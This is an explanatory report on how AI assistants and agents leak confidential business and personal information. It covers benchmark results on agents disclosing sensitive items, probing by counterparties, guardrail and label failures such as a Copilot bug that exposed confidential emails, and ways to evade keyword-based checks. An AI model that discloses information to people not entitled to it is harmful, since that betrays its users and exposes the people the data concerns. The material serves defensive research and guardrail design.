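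Barth and colleagues formalized the theory with five parameters in 2006, according to *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026). The parameters are the subject (whom the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle. A transmission principle is a condition on the flow of information, such as the subject's consent, a promise of confidence or a legal requirement. Nissenbaum's *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019) gives the example of a US health privacy rule that lets patients receive psychotherapy notes only with the psychiatrist's approval.

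The table applies the parameters to the supplier's offer. Any single change in the last column could turn a proper message into a leak.

| Parameter | Proper message | Change that could make it a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Marlow's own terms | Another dairy's terms |
| Sender | The sales representative for Marlow | A warehouse worker who found the offer on a printer |
| Recipient | Marlow's purchasing manager | A rival supplier |
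| Type of information | The price on offer | The lowest price the supplier would accept |
| Transmission principle | After the sales manager approves the offer | Before approval |

Changing the subject or the type of information normally changes the wording of the message, so a text classifier may be able to detect it, but the other three changes can leave every word the same.

All five parameters matter to people as well. Nissenbaum cites two large surveys she carried out with Kirsten Martin, in which people judged descriptions of information practices. When a description left out a parameter, people could interpret it in different ways. That may explain some of the disagreement between reviewers who label documents without knowing where they will go. But a system doesn't always need to ask for all five. In a hospital, for example, it can usually assume the subject is the patient.

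Purpose is harder to place. Some researchers treat it as part of the transmission principle, but Nissenbaum writes that she is increasingly persuaded that how the recipient will use the information should be a separate parameter, as her collaborator Anupam Datta had proposed. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of AI agents that call outside tools, notes that an agent may need to share a postal address to arrange a delivery but not to ask for product support. Knowing the recipient's role isn't enough to decide such cases. The supplier's auditor may see every customer's price during an audit, but not while shopping for drums for a relative's business.

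Nissenbaum developed the theory for personal information, so it needs some adjustment before a company can use it for trade secrets. The price of a drum isn't about a person, and who should see it depends mostly on contracts and management decisions rather than norms shared across society. Most adults could guess that a doctor shouldn't send test results to a patient's employer, but not whether the supplier lets its distributors see Marlow's price.

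### Workplace agents in *CI-Work*

A language model that can see the sender, recipient and task doesn't have the limits of a classifier that sees only the text, but it can still judge badly. *Loyal Agents* (2026) reports that in ConfAIde, an early test, GPT-4 revealed private information in inappropriate contexts 39% of the time.

*CI-Work* applies contextual integrity to business information. Fu and colleagues wrote 25 tasks by hand and produced another 100 with Gemini 3 Pro. In each task, an agent sends a message to a superior, a subordinate, a peer, another part of the organization, or an outsider, with equal numbers of tasks for each. GPT-5.2 wrote four pieces of information per task that the recipient needed and four on related subjects that the agent should withhold. The agent searched simulated email, chats and notes before sending its message, and GPT-5.2 judged which pieces of information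 the message contained.

| Model | Tasks with an improper disclosure | Sensitive items disclosed | Needed items conveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 6.1% | 53.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.3% | 8.4% | 76.9% |
| GPT-4o | 21.3% | 8.8% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.9% | 12.1% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 11.2% | 93.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 31.1% | 14.6% | 96.2% |
| o3 | 32.2% | 13.4% | 92.8% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 42.6% | 22.0% | 87.7% |
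| Grok-3 | 50.9% | 26.7% | 95.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 had the fewest improper disclosures, but it also left out almost half of what the recipients needed. Across models and types of recipient, agents that conveyed more of the needed information tended to leak more, with a moderate correlation of about 0.4. Conveying more did not always mean leaking more, since Kimi-K2 conveyed slightly more of the needed information than Grok-3 but disclosed about half as many sensitive items.

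Under Nissenbaum's theory, usefulness and privacy don't have to conflict, because sending people information they should have doesn't violate any norm. An agent that judged every item correctly would send all the information the recipient needs without sending anything sensitive.

Telling GPT-5 to protect privacy made it withhold more of the information it needed to share, as well as more sensitive information. When Fu and colleagues added a general privacy instruction to its prompt, the share of tasks with an improper disclosure fell from 27.8% to 21.3%, but the share of needed items conveyed fell from 93.0% to 81.0%. The test had 500 items of each kind, so GPT-5 withheld roughly 11 more sensitive items and 60 more needed ones. A second prompt told it to consider the roles of sender and recipient and whether each item was appropriate. With that prompt, it withheld about as many sensitive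 items as with the first, but only about 40 more needed items than without a privacy prompt.

More computing power didn't solve the problem. Larger versions of GPT-4.1 conveyed more of the needed items but also leaked more, perhaps because smaller versions overlooked sensitive details in long documents. Longer reasoning reduced GPT-5's leaks only slightly.

The agents generally leaked less to outsiders than to people inside the company, and more to superiors than to subordinates. GPT-4.1, for example, disclosed information improperly in 42.5% of tasks involving a superior and 8.3% of those involving an outsider. This suggests that the models take some account of the recipient. But the tasks also differed in content, so the gap doesn't measure the recipient's effect alone. A better test would keep the items the same and vary the recipient.

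The user's instructions mattered too. Asking GPT-5 to be thorough increased its leaks, and the share of tasks with an improper disclosure nearly doubled when the user named particular sources or details to include. In one example, a manager tells the agent to mention to an engineer, Ethan, that she has considered delaying his promotion. The test counts this as sensitive, but a manager may be entitled to tell Ethan that, and a guardrail would need a company rule to justify overruling her.

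### Whose norms does the test measure?

Three employees with corporate privacy training checked the labels for 25 of the tasks in *CI-Work*. They agreed with the model's labels on 95.0%, 91.5% and 82.5% of items, and with one another on 81.0% to 88.5%. So the labels match these employees' views of ordinary office conduct fairly well. But the labels don't represent any particular organization's rules, and Fu and colleagues warn that norms vary between organizations.

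The method also removed some difficult cases. GPT-5.2 classified each item without seeing its intended label, and rewrote any that it found ambiguous or placed in the wrong category. Real files contain many ambiguous items. The judging model disagreed with the employees' majority view in 43 cases. In 38 of them, the employees saw a disclosure that the model missed, so the true leakage rates may be somewhat higher.

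Clean labels are hard to write, as the example of the walk-away price shows. A real estate manager asks an agent to negotiate a lease, and the agent tells the landlord that the company's maximum is $52 per square foot and that it will walk away at $54. The test lists both figures as sensitive, but they also appear in a draft term sheet that it lists as needed for the task. The agent therefore has to work out that only part of the term sheet is fit to send.

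A landlord also has a reason to press for the figures. *Loyal Agents* examines recipients who probe for information they can use against the agent's user, a threat that ordinary norms of sharing don't cover.

### Agents from late 2026

Newer models than the nine in *CI-Work* still leak in tests designed to provoke leaks. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 combinations of a model and an agent framework, the software that connects a model to its tools. Each combination did 936 tasks in simulated applications such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. For the better-known models, the table shows the share of tasks in which at least one protected detail reached somebody who shouldn't have it.

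| Model | Framework | Leaked in one run | Leaked in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenClaw | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenClaw | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI Agents SDK | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | Google ADK | 87.3% | 95.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google ADK | 94.4% | 98.2% |

All 12 agents completed more than 93% of the tasks, but that didn't guarantee discretion. In one case, a recruiter asked GPT-6 Astra to send a hiring manager an update on a job candidate, and the update included a sensitive record from the candidate's background check.

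These rates are much too high to be estimates for everyday work. Guo and colleagues rewrote the instructions to encourage oversharing, for example by asking for a briefing that needed no other documents. They then kept only the tasks in which another agent, based on GPT-5.6 Sol, had leaked something. They also didn't show the tested agents the rules that defined a leak. The comparison between agents is more informative, though selecting tasks in which one OpenAI model had leaked something may have put its successor, GPT-6 Astra, at a disadvantage.

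The agents leaked less of the data that people usually recognize as sensitive. On average, they leaked 17.1% of the protected credit card details and 29.4% of the Social Security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. The test covered personal data, but a company would have reason to worry about the same pattern in its business information, since a walk-away price looks as ordinary as a hotel booking.

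The results also varied from run to run, which makes a program hard to test because it can pass once and fail the next time on the same message. According to an abstract quoted in *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026), GPT-5's violations in another test, CIMemories, rose from 0.1% to 9.6% as the number of tasks grew from 1 to 40, and reached 25.1% when it ran the same prompt five times.

### Leaks that build up in conversation

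An agent that answers questions has several chances to reveal something. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) extended CIMemories to conversations between two agents. One agent had an average of 147 details about an invented person and contacted the other for a purpose such as negotiating with a landlord. The study covered 4,410 combinations of two people and a task. It used seven open models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial models.

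Models sometimes leak more in longer conversations. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, revealed about 1.6% of the inappropriate details in one-turn conversations and about 5% in six-turn ones, which can amount to several details per conversation. Llama-3.1-8B stayed below 1%, but it also shared only about a quarter of the details its tasks required.

Sharma and colleagues also tried explaining contextual integrity in the prompt and telling the agents to consider sender, recipient and task. At six turns, this reduced Qwen3-4B-Thinking's leakage by about two percentage points and barely changed the Llama models' already low rates. A prompt that stressed completing the task increased leakage by 39% on average, even though it also included an instruction not to share private information.

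### Training a model to decide what to share

Instead of relying on a prompt, developers can train a model to make these decisions. Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, first asked models to reason about whether each detail was appropriate to share. They then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make responses with high scores more likely. Lan's dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), explains the scoring:

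score = share of required details included − share of restricted details included

Suppose an email to Marlow should include four details, such as the price and the delivery date, and leave out both the supplier's costs and another customer's discount. A draft with three of the required details and one restricted detail scores 3/4 − 1/2 = 0.25. A draft with none of the six details scores 0, so the model can't do well just by refusing. A response in the wrong format scores −1.

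GPT-4 wrote the 590 training examples and 73 test examples. After training, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 left out all the restricted details in 75.0% of tests, up from 46.9%. The share of responses that included every required detail rose slightly, from 62.5% to 67.2%. Only 48.4% of the trained model's responses did both, up from 29.7% before training.

The improvement carried over to PrivacyLens, a separate test with longer contexts and privacy judgements made by people, so the model had learned more than the patterns in GPT-4's examples. The share of the same model's helpful responses that leaked information fell from 52.4% to 45.7% with the reasoning prompt, and to 33.9% with training.

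The scoring relies on keywords, so a draft that described the supplier's costs in other words could avoid the penalty. Fingerprinting has the same weakness. The training also taught general norms. The dissertation suggests adding an organization's own restrictions to the scoring or the prompt, but leaves this to future work.

### Giving the model a company's rules

If a model doesn't know a company's rules, the company can write them down for it. Some recent tests give models written rules in this way. *POLAR-Bench* (2026) gives an agent a user's written preferences about what it may share, what it may share only in general terms, and what it must not share. *Doc-PP* (2026) supplies a document with a policy and checks whether the model's answers reveal protected information indirectly.

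Of these tests, the one by Srivastav, Pape and colleagues (2026) in *Contextual Candour* is the closest to a company's situation. They invented business records on subjects such as finance, personnel and customer accounts, and divided the information into eight levels of sensitivity. A policy specified which levels an intern, an analyst, a manager and an executive could see. The model received a full record, a question and the reader's role. When asked about quarterly performance, for example, it could tell an analyst the revenue trend but could reveal the merger plans only to an executive.

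Even with the policy in the prompt, three small open models revealed something the reader wasn't allowed to know in 43% to 49% of cases. Training them with a score that penalized leaks, including paraphrases and rounded figures, reduced this to between 6% and 17%. Their answers remained accurate at least 93% of the time, so they hadn't just stopped answering. Srivastav and colleagues report that stronger models that were prompted but not trained this way didn't match the trained ones.

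The results on medical records were less consistent. Training reduced leaks from 58% to 10% for the Qwen model, but only from 45% to 38% for the Llama model, so a company can't assume the method would work as well on its own files as on the invented business records.

The policy was also simpler than most companies' rules. Each role could see everything the role below it could see, while in a real company the finance and personnel managers may each have files the other can't open. The trained models had learned one fixed policy, so changing the rules could mean retraining them. The roles also didn't account for purpose. An executive may read the merger plans to prepare for a board meeting, but that doesn't mean an assistant should quote them in her email to a supplier.

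## Can access permissions replace a judgement about content?

A company that writes a sharing policy for a language model partly duplicates its file system's records of who may open each document. Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft propose applying those records to everything an AI system does with a document. The system could train on it, retrieve it or use it in an answer only if everyone involved in the interaction may open it.

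One objection to content filters is that they are probabilistic, so they catch any given leak only some of the time. Another is that a filter can't identify the source of an answer. This is clearest when a model has been trained on a company's personnel files. If Bob can't open those files and asks the model about pay, it might paraphrase the pay policy in them, and a filter couldn't distinguish that from an answer based on a handbook he has already read.

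### Only what everyone may open

The rule is strictest for a model that a company trains on its own documents, because the model's output may reveal their contents to anyone who uses it. A person may therefore use the model only if they have permission to open every document in its training set.

Bhatt and colleagues represent permissions as a graph, with lines joining each document to the people, or groups of people, on its access control list. Suppose Marlow Dairy's supplier has three employees: Alice in sales, Carol in production, and Bob, who manages them both. The table shows who can open the supplier's four documents.

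| Document | Alice | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff handbook | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Price list | Yes | Yes | No |
| Offer to Marlow | Yes | Yes | No |
| Production schedule | No | Yes | Yes |

To train a model safely, the company must choose a group of people and a set of documents that everyone in the group can open. In graph theory, this pairing is called a biclique.

| People who may use the model | Documents it may learn from | People × documents |
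|---|---|---|
| Bob | All four | 4 |
| Alice and Bob | Handbook, price list, offer | 6 |
| Bob and Carol | Handbook, production schedule | 4 |
| All three | Handbook | 3 |

If everyone who uses a model must have permission to read every document it was trained on, adding a user can never add a document to the training set. A model for the whole company can be trained only on the handbook, which everyone can read, and a model trained on all the documents can be used only by Bob, the one person who can read them all.

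The loss could be severe in a larger company. If each employee could open a random 90% of the documents, all ten employees in a group could open only about 35% of them (0.9¹⁰). Real permissions overlap more than that because companies usually grant them to whole departments.

If an administrator chooses the audience, software can find the permitted documents by checking each access list once. If no audience is chosen, Bhatt and colleagues look for the biclique with the most lines, which here is Alice and Bob with three documents. No known method finds the largest one quickly in every large graph, so they use a shortcut. For each distinct access list, the software collects every document that everyone on the list can open, then adds anyone else who can open all of those documents. It keeps the largest result. Microsoft offers a version of this in Copilot Tuning, a product for training models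 on a company's own files.

An assistant that looks up documents while drafting a message can check the recipients' permissions. If Alice asks for an email to Bob with a copy to Carol, and the handbook is the only document all three may read, the assistant may by default use only the handbook. An assistant that shows Alice its drafts may ask for her explicit consent to include material that a recipient lacks permission to read, but one that sends email without her review must leave that material out.

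### Labels that follow the information

A summary of a confidential document is a new document with its own access list, so the original's permissions don't automatically protect it. Information-flow control addresses this by labelling information and carrying the label over to anything derived from it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) credits the idea partly to a 1976 paper by Denning.

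Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe labels that list the people who may read something. Only people who may read all the sources may read the result. If an assistant combines the offer to Marlow with the production schedule, the calculation is:

{Alice, Bob} ∩ {Bob, Carol} = {Bob}

Before the assistant sends the result, software checks that every recipient is in the final set. The check doesn't depend on the wording, so "Leeds winds down before April" would keep the label of the Leeds memo even though the two texts share no fingerprint. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a system that applies this method to summaries and paraphrases. *Flowsh* (2026) describes one that stores the labels with an agent's files, so they remain available in later sessions.

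The labels can quickly become too strict. It is hard to tell which inputs influenced a language model's answer, so these systems generally assume that all of them did. Once an agent has read the handbook, the offer and the production schedule, everything it writes is labelled for Bob alone, even a sentence about canteen hours. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this "label explosion" and describes tracking labels through language models as an open problem.

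Costa and colleagues reduce the problem by keeping the main model from reading restricted documents. The agent can pass such a document to a tool unread, or ask a separate, isolated model a question about it and accept only a limited answer, such as yes or no. A company could allow wider release of these answers because they carry so little information. That is reasonable for "Has the offer to Marlow expired?", but a one-word answer to "Is the Leeds office closing?" would reveal the secret.

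The method also controls only direct flows of information. An agent that read the Leeds memo and then cancelled the office's cleaning contract might reveal the closure without quoting the memo.

Microsoft's commercial products use a simpler version with ranked sensitivity labels. *Copilot Created the Document* (Kusenberg, 2026) reports that, since July 2026, a file that Copilot generates gets the highest label found in the data it used. Kusenberg, a consultant, had Copilot write a report from invented material labelled Highly Confidential, and the report got the same label.

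Giving a document the highest label among its sources can be less strict than limiting it to people who can read all of those sources. Suppose a company has one label for finance files and another for personnel files, and ranks the finance label higher. A report drawing on both would get the finance label, so finance staff might be able to read details from personnel files they couldn't open.

Label coverage is also incomplete. Copilot can turn documents into an audio summary, which gets the strictest label among those documents when a user saves it to OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service. Audio that stays in a Copilot notebook has no label for now, according to Windows Forum's *Copilot Audio Overview Inherits Strictest Purview Label When Saved to OneDrive* (2026).

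### When an assistant ignores a label

A confidentiality label protects content only if the software checks it. In early 2026, Copilot Chat used emails labelled confidential in its answers, although companies had set up data loss prevention (DLP) rules to prevent this. The cause was a coding error that affected users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Customers reported the problem on January 21, and Microsoft was rolling out a fix by February 10.

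Turner reports in *Microsoft Error Sees Confidential Emails Exposed to AI Tool Copilot* that Microsoft maintained no unauthorized access had occurred. The emails were in users' own folders, so the permissions still worked when the label rule failed. That supports Bhatt and colleagues' preference for permissions. However, the incident also shows that a fixed rule can fail because of a bug in the code that applies it, and a permission check could have a similar bug.

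After the fix, an Office365ITPros writer tested the rule with a confidential email about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot refused to disclose the contents but said it had found an internal reference to the project. The writer already knew about the email, but if a project were a secret merger, confirming that a file exists could itself be a leak.

### Files that too many people can open

Microsoft calls oversharing, where permissions are broader than anyone intended, one of the most common risks when companies introduce Copilot.

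Audits of two US agencies found the problem in SharePoint, Microsoft's service for sharing files within an organization. At the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), an employee complained that staff could search for a colleague and find documents such as reference checks and details of veterans' surgery. VA OIG's *Improper Sharing of Sensitive Information on Cloud-Based Collaborative Applications* (2025) confirmed that people with no business need could open sensitive personal information, and concluded that the problem was national. VA had made files in Teams, its chat and collaboration software, private by default, but users could change the settings.

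The IRS's records were too poor to show whether its permissions were right. TIGTA's *SharePoint Online Access and Security Controls Need Improvement* (2026) examined three IRS sites with 479 authorized users. The IRS couldn't justify access for 415 of them (87%). Some or all of the 415 may have needed the files, but nobody could establish who had granted them access, when, or whether they still needed it.

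The auditors also found that seven of 20 SharePoint sites held personal or tax information that didn't belong there and lacked the correct sensitivity label. One site held nearly 2,000 tax return files. An assistant that obeyed every permission and label could have shown those files to any user of the site. The auditors chose the sites by judgement, so these figures can't be used to estimate a rate for the whole agency.

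Companies seem to have similar trouble, though the figures come from vendors with a commercial interest in the problem. Varonis' *2025 State of Data Security Report* (2025) found that 90% of 1,000 organizations had sensitive files that every employee could reach through Copilot, and only one in ten had labelled files. A single exposed file may be enough to put an organization in the 90%, but Varonis also counted an average of more than 25,000 exposed sensitive folders per organization.

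These risks have slowed the adoption of AI assistants. Palmer (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns*, describes a survey by CoreView, which also advises companies to tighten their Microsoft 365 controls. Two-thirds of the organizations surveyed had delayed or cancelled Copilot. In that group, 73% of respondents, or about half of all respondents, blamed the risk that AI would reveal confidential internal information.

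Overly broad permissions did less damage when finding a file took hours. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the AI security company Zenity, told John that companies had relied on the effort of searching to deter curious employees, but AI agents don't get tired or frustrated. An employee might never have found a layoff plan in a neglected folder, but her AI assistant could find it while helping with her annual goals.

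### What an access list leaves out

Outside recipients usually aren't on any internal access list. Bhatt and colleagues' rule is safe here but restrictive, because if Bob works for another company, the assistant must use a general public model instead of one trained on company files. The supplier could give Marlow Dairy access to a shared folder for its own offers, but somebody would have to decide what belonged there. Otherwise, the assistant must ask Alice before it uses the $84 price. If it asks about every customer email, she may start approving requests without reading them.

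*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* handles this gap by requiring a further decision before sensitive records go to a recipient whose status is unknown. Its checker receives the source records as well as the outgoing text, which helps it detect paraphrases and coded references. But this means the system still relies on a judgement about content when the permissions don't cover a case.

Knowledge that people remember has no access list either. Robert Martin, the Ohio employee who won 15 clients by relying on his memory, took no documents that a permission system could have protected. An employee who types a furnace setting from memory into a chatbot creates a new text with no recorded source. Label tracking would begin with that text, and its first label might be wrong.

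Permission to read something doesn't include permission to pass it on, and VA's policy treats the two separately. It bars staff from looking at sensitive personal information without a business need, and requires those who have one to avoid unauthorized disclosure. Bhatt and colleagues' rule covers part of the second duty by checking that every recipient has permission to read the information. It doesn't check why the information is being shared, so it would let one manager quote an employee's medical file to another in an email about the holiday rota if both could open the file.

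Permissions can also change after a model has learned from a document. If Alice moves out of sales and loses access to the price list, the supplier must stop her from using any model trained on it. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that a system has to stay secure as access lists change.

### Can companies correct their permissions?

Bhatt and colleagues accept that access lists may contain mistakes, and say that companies must find and fix them. Access lists are easier to check and correct than classifiers. An administrator who sees that the production team can open the price list can remove the team and know exactly what will change. It is often much harder to learn why a language model labelled one quotation confidential and another harmless, and retraining it to correct one answer may change others. Simple classifiers are easier to inspect than language models, since an administrator can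 at least read the weight given to each word.

Microsoft advises companies to identify high-risk sites first, limit Copilot's use of them, and then correct the permissions. Correcting the permissions takes longer, and the limits reduce exposure in the meantime.

An access audit requires records, and the IRS didn't have them. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration found that 52% of the agency's 18,353 SharePoint sites relied on logs to show who had granted access, but the IRS didn't switch those logs on until October 2024. Site administrators therefore couldn't carry out the required access reviews for almost three years. The IRS has since told site owners to review the logs every month.

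A reviewer also needs to know what is in the files. Nobody can decide whether Carol should be able to open a folder without knowing that it contains the price list. IRS sites hold about 5,000 files on average. When the agency moved to the new version of SharePoint, it lost its automated scanner for sensitive data, and administrators had to check the files one by one. TIGTA recommended a new scanning tool, and the IRS plans to introduce one. Correcting permissions on that scale therefore depends partly on software that recognizes sensitive content, and such software makes errors.

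Microsoft is also adding a content check to its permissions and labels. It plans to let companies keep unlabelled files and emails out of answers from Cowork, one of its AI assistants, if Microsoft's software has already classified them as sensitive. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) gives an estimated release date of January 2027. Such a check could catch a tax return in a folder open to the whole agency. If it missed a payroll file, that file's permissions would still apply.

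## What would a leakage guardrail need to be told?

An access list can show who may open the folder containing Marlow Dairy's offer, but not that the sales manager has approved the price, that Marlow may now receive it, or that the supplier will publish it in June. A guardrail can use such facts only if somebody writes them down or connects it to the systems that hold them. The table shows a completed specification for the sentence "We can offer Marlow Dairy the 20-litre drum at $84 a unit."

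| Field | Entry for Marlow's price | Where the entry comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Information and owner | The $84 unit price in the offer to Marlow, in any wording; the sales manager owns it | A person decides |
| Source of its status | The sales manager's decision; no law or contract applies | Records of laws and contracts; otherwise a person decides |
| Start and end | From the first draft on March 2 until the supplier publishes the price or the offer expires on June 30 | The sales system and publication records |
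| Recipients and purposes | Sales staff; Marlow's purchasing manager, after approval; the auditor, for the audit | Customer and staff records; purpose may need a person |
| Already public | The drum's dimensions and its $92 list price | The website and published price lists |
| Sensitive together | The number of drums in a delivery and the invoice total | A person, perhaps with suggestions from a model trained on examples |
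| When unsure | Hold the message and ask the sales manager; block it if the address belongs to a known competitor | A person decides |
| Override | The sales manager, or the finance director when she is away; never the sender | A person decides; the staff directory shows who is away |
| Tolerated errors | Hold at most 1% of permitted messages that contain the price; miss at most 5% of leaks | A person decides; a test measures the actual rates |

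### What goes wrong without each field

A guardrail needs a precise description of the confidential information. Otherwise, it has to protect the whole sales folder, including dimensions anybody can read on the website. Each entry also needs an owner who can answer questions about it and remove it later. A trained classifier can find other wordings of the price, but it can't determine what the company wants to protect.

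The source of a confidential status determines who can change it. The sales manager can lift secrecy she chose herself, but not secrecy that the company promised a resin supplier in a contract. If the entry doesn't record the source, staff may release information they have no authority to release.

Without an end date, the guardrail blocks messages about a price that is already public. A missing start date matters mostly in investigations, where the company can't tell whether a message was a leak when it was sent. A classifier can't learn either date from examples of the sentence.

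If the guardrail has no list of recipients, it must treat the offer to Marlow as if it were sent to a rival. Given the list, it can look up Marlow's purchasing manager in the customer database. Software can sometimes infer the offer's purpose from earlier messages, but often only the sender knows it.

A guardrail needs public facts to detect some leaks as well as to avoid false alarms. For example, "Marlow gets $8 off list" discloses Marlow's price to anyone who knows the list price is $92, and the guardrail needs that figure to recognize the leak.

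An invoice for $16,800 and a delivery note for 200 drums both look routine, but together they reveal a price of $84 a drum. Unless the guardrail has been told that this combination is confidential, it could let both documents go to the same haulage company. It also needs a record of what each recipient has already received. Staff can list the combinations they foresee, and a model might suggest others from past cases.

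If nobody decides what a guardrail should do in doubtful cases, the software's default applies. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes PayPal's gateway for requests to language models, which has a separate data protection policy for each use. The gateway can block a request, redact sensitive details, or replace them with substitutes that it can later reverse. If a data protection check can't finish, the gateway doesn't send the request. That is a sensible default for payment data, but a salesperson whose offer is due within the hour could lose the order.

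Somebody also needs the authority to release a held message. Otherwise an urgent offer can be held all weekend, or every sender can dismiss the warning.

If the company doesn't set the error rates it will tolerate, whoever installs the software sets them, perhaps without noticing. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a platform in which each request can specify the categories to detect, including data leakage, and a sensitivity threshold between 0 and 1. The sales manager can't tell from a threshold of 0.7 how many offers will be late. She has to decide how many late offers she will accept, and somebody has to find the matching threshold by testing.

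### Three messages

On March 10, a sales representative sends the sentence to Marlow's purchasing manager. The guardrail recognizes the price, finds the address in the customer database, finds the sales manager's approval from March 5, and lets the message go.

That afternoon the representative sends the sentence again, and the email program fills in the address of someone at a rival supplier. The words and the approval are the same, but the guardrail blocks the message because the address belongs to a known competitor, which isn't a permitted recipient. If the address had been unfamiliar, the guardrail would have held the message until the sales manager had looked at it.

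On June 1 the supplier publishes a new list price of $84. On June 10 the representative sends the same sentence to the rival, and the guardrail lets it through because the price is no longer confidential. This works only if somebody has recorded the publication. The company must also be willing to let the rival learn that it is making Marlow an offer, which the price list doesn't reveal. If it wants to keep its customers' identities confidential, it needs a separate entry for them, and the guardrail should then stop the June 10 message.

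### Writing the rules in symbols

*Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, 2006) translates parts of Nissenbaum's theory into formal logic. Its rules focus more than access control systems do on whom the information is about, how it is transmitted, and what people have done before or must do afterwards.

The rules are of two kinds. A positive norm permits a flow of information under some condition, and a negative norm forbids a flow unless some condition holds. Datta, Blocki and colleagues, in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, explain how to combine them. If *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on are the positive norms that apply to a message, and *N*₁, *N*₂ and so on are the negative ones, the message complies when this formula is true:

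(*P*₁ ∨ *P*₂ ∨ …) ∧ (*N*₁ ∧ *N*₂ ∧ …)

The symbol ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and", so a message must satisfy at least one positive norm and every negative norm. The supplier could have a positive norm that lets sales staff send customers their own offers and a negative norm that forbids sending any offer before approval.

In one of Datta and colleagues' examples, a hospital may send a patient's health information only to the patient's doctor for treatment, or with the patient's earlier consent. A rule for Marlow's price can have the same structure. For every message *m*, recipient *r* and time *t*:

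SendsOut(*m*, *r*, *t*) ∧ StatesPrice(*m*) → Ended(*t*) ∨ (MarlowBuyer(*r*) ∧ ApprovedBefore(*t*)) ∨ (Auditor(*r*) ∧ ForAudit(*m*))

A message sent outside the company may state Marlow's price only if at least one of three things is true: the price is no longer confidential, the recipient is Marlow's buyer and the sales manager has already approved the offer, or the recipient is the auditor and the message is for the audit.

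Datta and colleagues let each condition be true, false or unknown. A condition may be unknown because a database is unavailable, because it depends on a future event, or because it concerns somebody's purpose or belief. Their program checks as much of the rule as it can against the records and returns the rest. If the representative sends the price to the auditor in March, the program can check everything except whether the message is for the audit. A person then has one specific question to answer, which is more useful than a warning that the message is 60% likely to be a leak.

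They used this logic to write out the whole US health privacy rule and checked simulated logs against it, but they assumed that the sender had tagged each message with the kinds of information it contained. In the rule for Marlow, another program has to determine whether StatesPrice(*m*) is true. A pattern can find "$84", but recognizing that "Marlow gets $8 off list" states a price probably requires a language model. If the model misses it, the rule doesn't apply and the message is sent.

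### Classifiers that read a written policy

A company can also give a language model a written policy along with each message, much as Google's customers can describe their labels to Gemini.

In *PolicyGuard*, Park, Kim and Shim (2026) gave models a written policy for screening prompts to AI coding assistants. The 106-line policy lists categories such as customer information and proprietary code, gives conditions for allowing, blocking or reviewing a prompt, and includes 12 worked examples. The best model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, stopped 355 of 368 sensitive prompts (96.5%) and 17 of 559 harmless ones. With a one-line instruction in place of the policy, the same model stopped only 60.1% of the sensitive prompts.

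The choice of model mattered too. With the same policy, Llama 3.1 8B caught 64.1% of sensitive prompts and wrongly stopped 14.7% of harmless ones. The abstract says the policy caught at least 86.4% on all four models, but that figure leaves out the Llama result.

These prompts were artificial, and more than a quarter of the sensitive ones in the whole collection were attempts to manipulate the classifier, a different task from finding a leak. Much of the confidential business information carried a restriction marking, and the policy required the model to block such markings. Four of the 13 misses were confidential business data without a marking, and two were partial details that were sensitive only in combination. The classifier also had no information about the recipient. That matters little when every prompt goes to the same coding assistant, but would matter a great deal for email.

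In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained models to apply policies of up to 100 rules to records of an AI agent's actions. Some of their examples share the same record but have different policies, so sending a document violates one policy and is allowed under the other. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, was right on 89.5% of 1,000 test examples, and on 88.4% of those with more than 50 rules.

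The table compares these results with those of GPT-5.2, a model OpenAI has since replaced. DynaBench is a separate test with custom rules. The share of permitted items flagged is calculated from the published scores. The last column uses the same error rates but assumes that only one item in 1,000 is a violation.

| System and test | Violations caught | Permitted items flagged | Precision in the test | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
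|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuard's best model, own test | 96.5% | 3.0% | 95.4% | 3.1% |
| AdaGuard 8B, own test | 82.2% | 3.2% | 96.3% | 2.5% |
| AdaGuard 8B, DynaBench | 74.9% | 21.4% | 77.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.2, AdaGuard's test | 93.8% | 41.6% | 69.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2, DynaBench | 74.9% | 9.1% | 88.9% | 0.8% |

GPT-5.2 flagged 42% of permitted items in one test and 9% in the other, so a company can't assume an error rate from someone else's test will hold for its own policy. Training on a particular set of policies can also make a model look better than it is. DynaGuard, another model of this kind, was right on 80.1% of DynaBench examples but only 64.1% of AdaGuard's. *LPG* (2026) warns that DynaGuard has probably adapted to DynaBench's wording because it learned from that benchmark's training examples.

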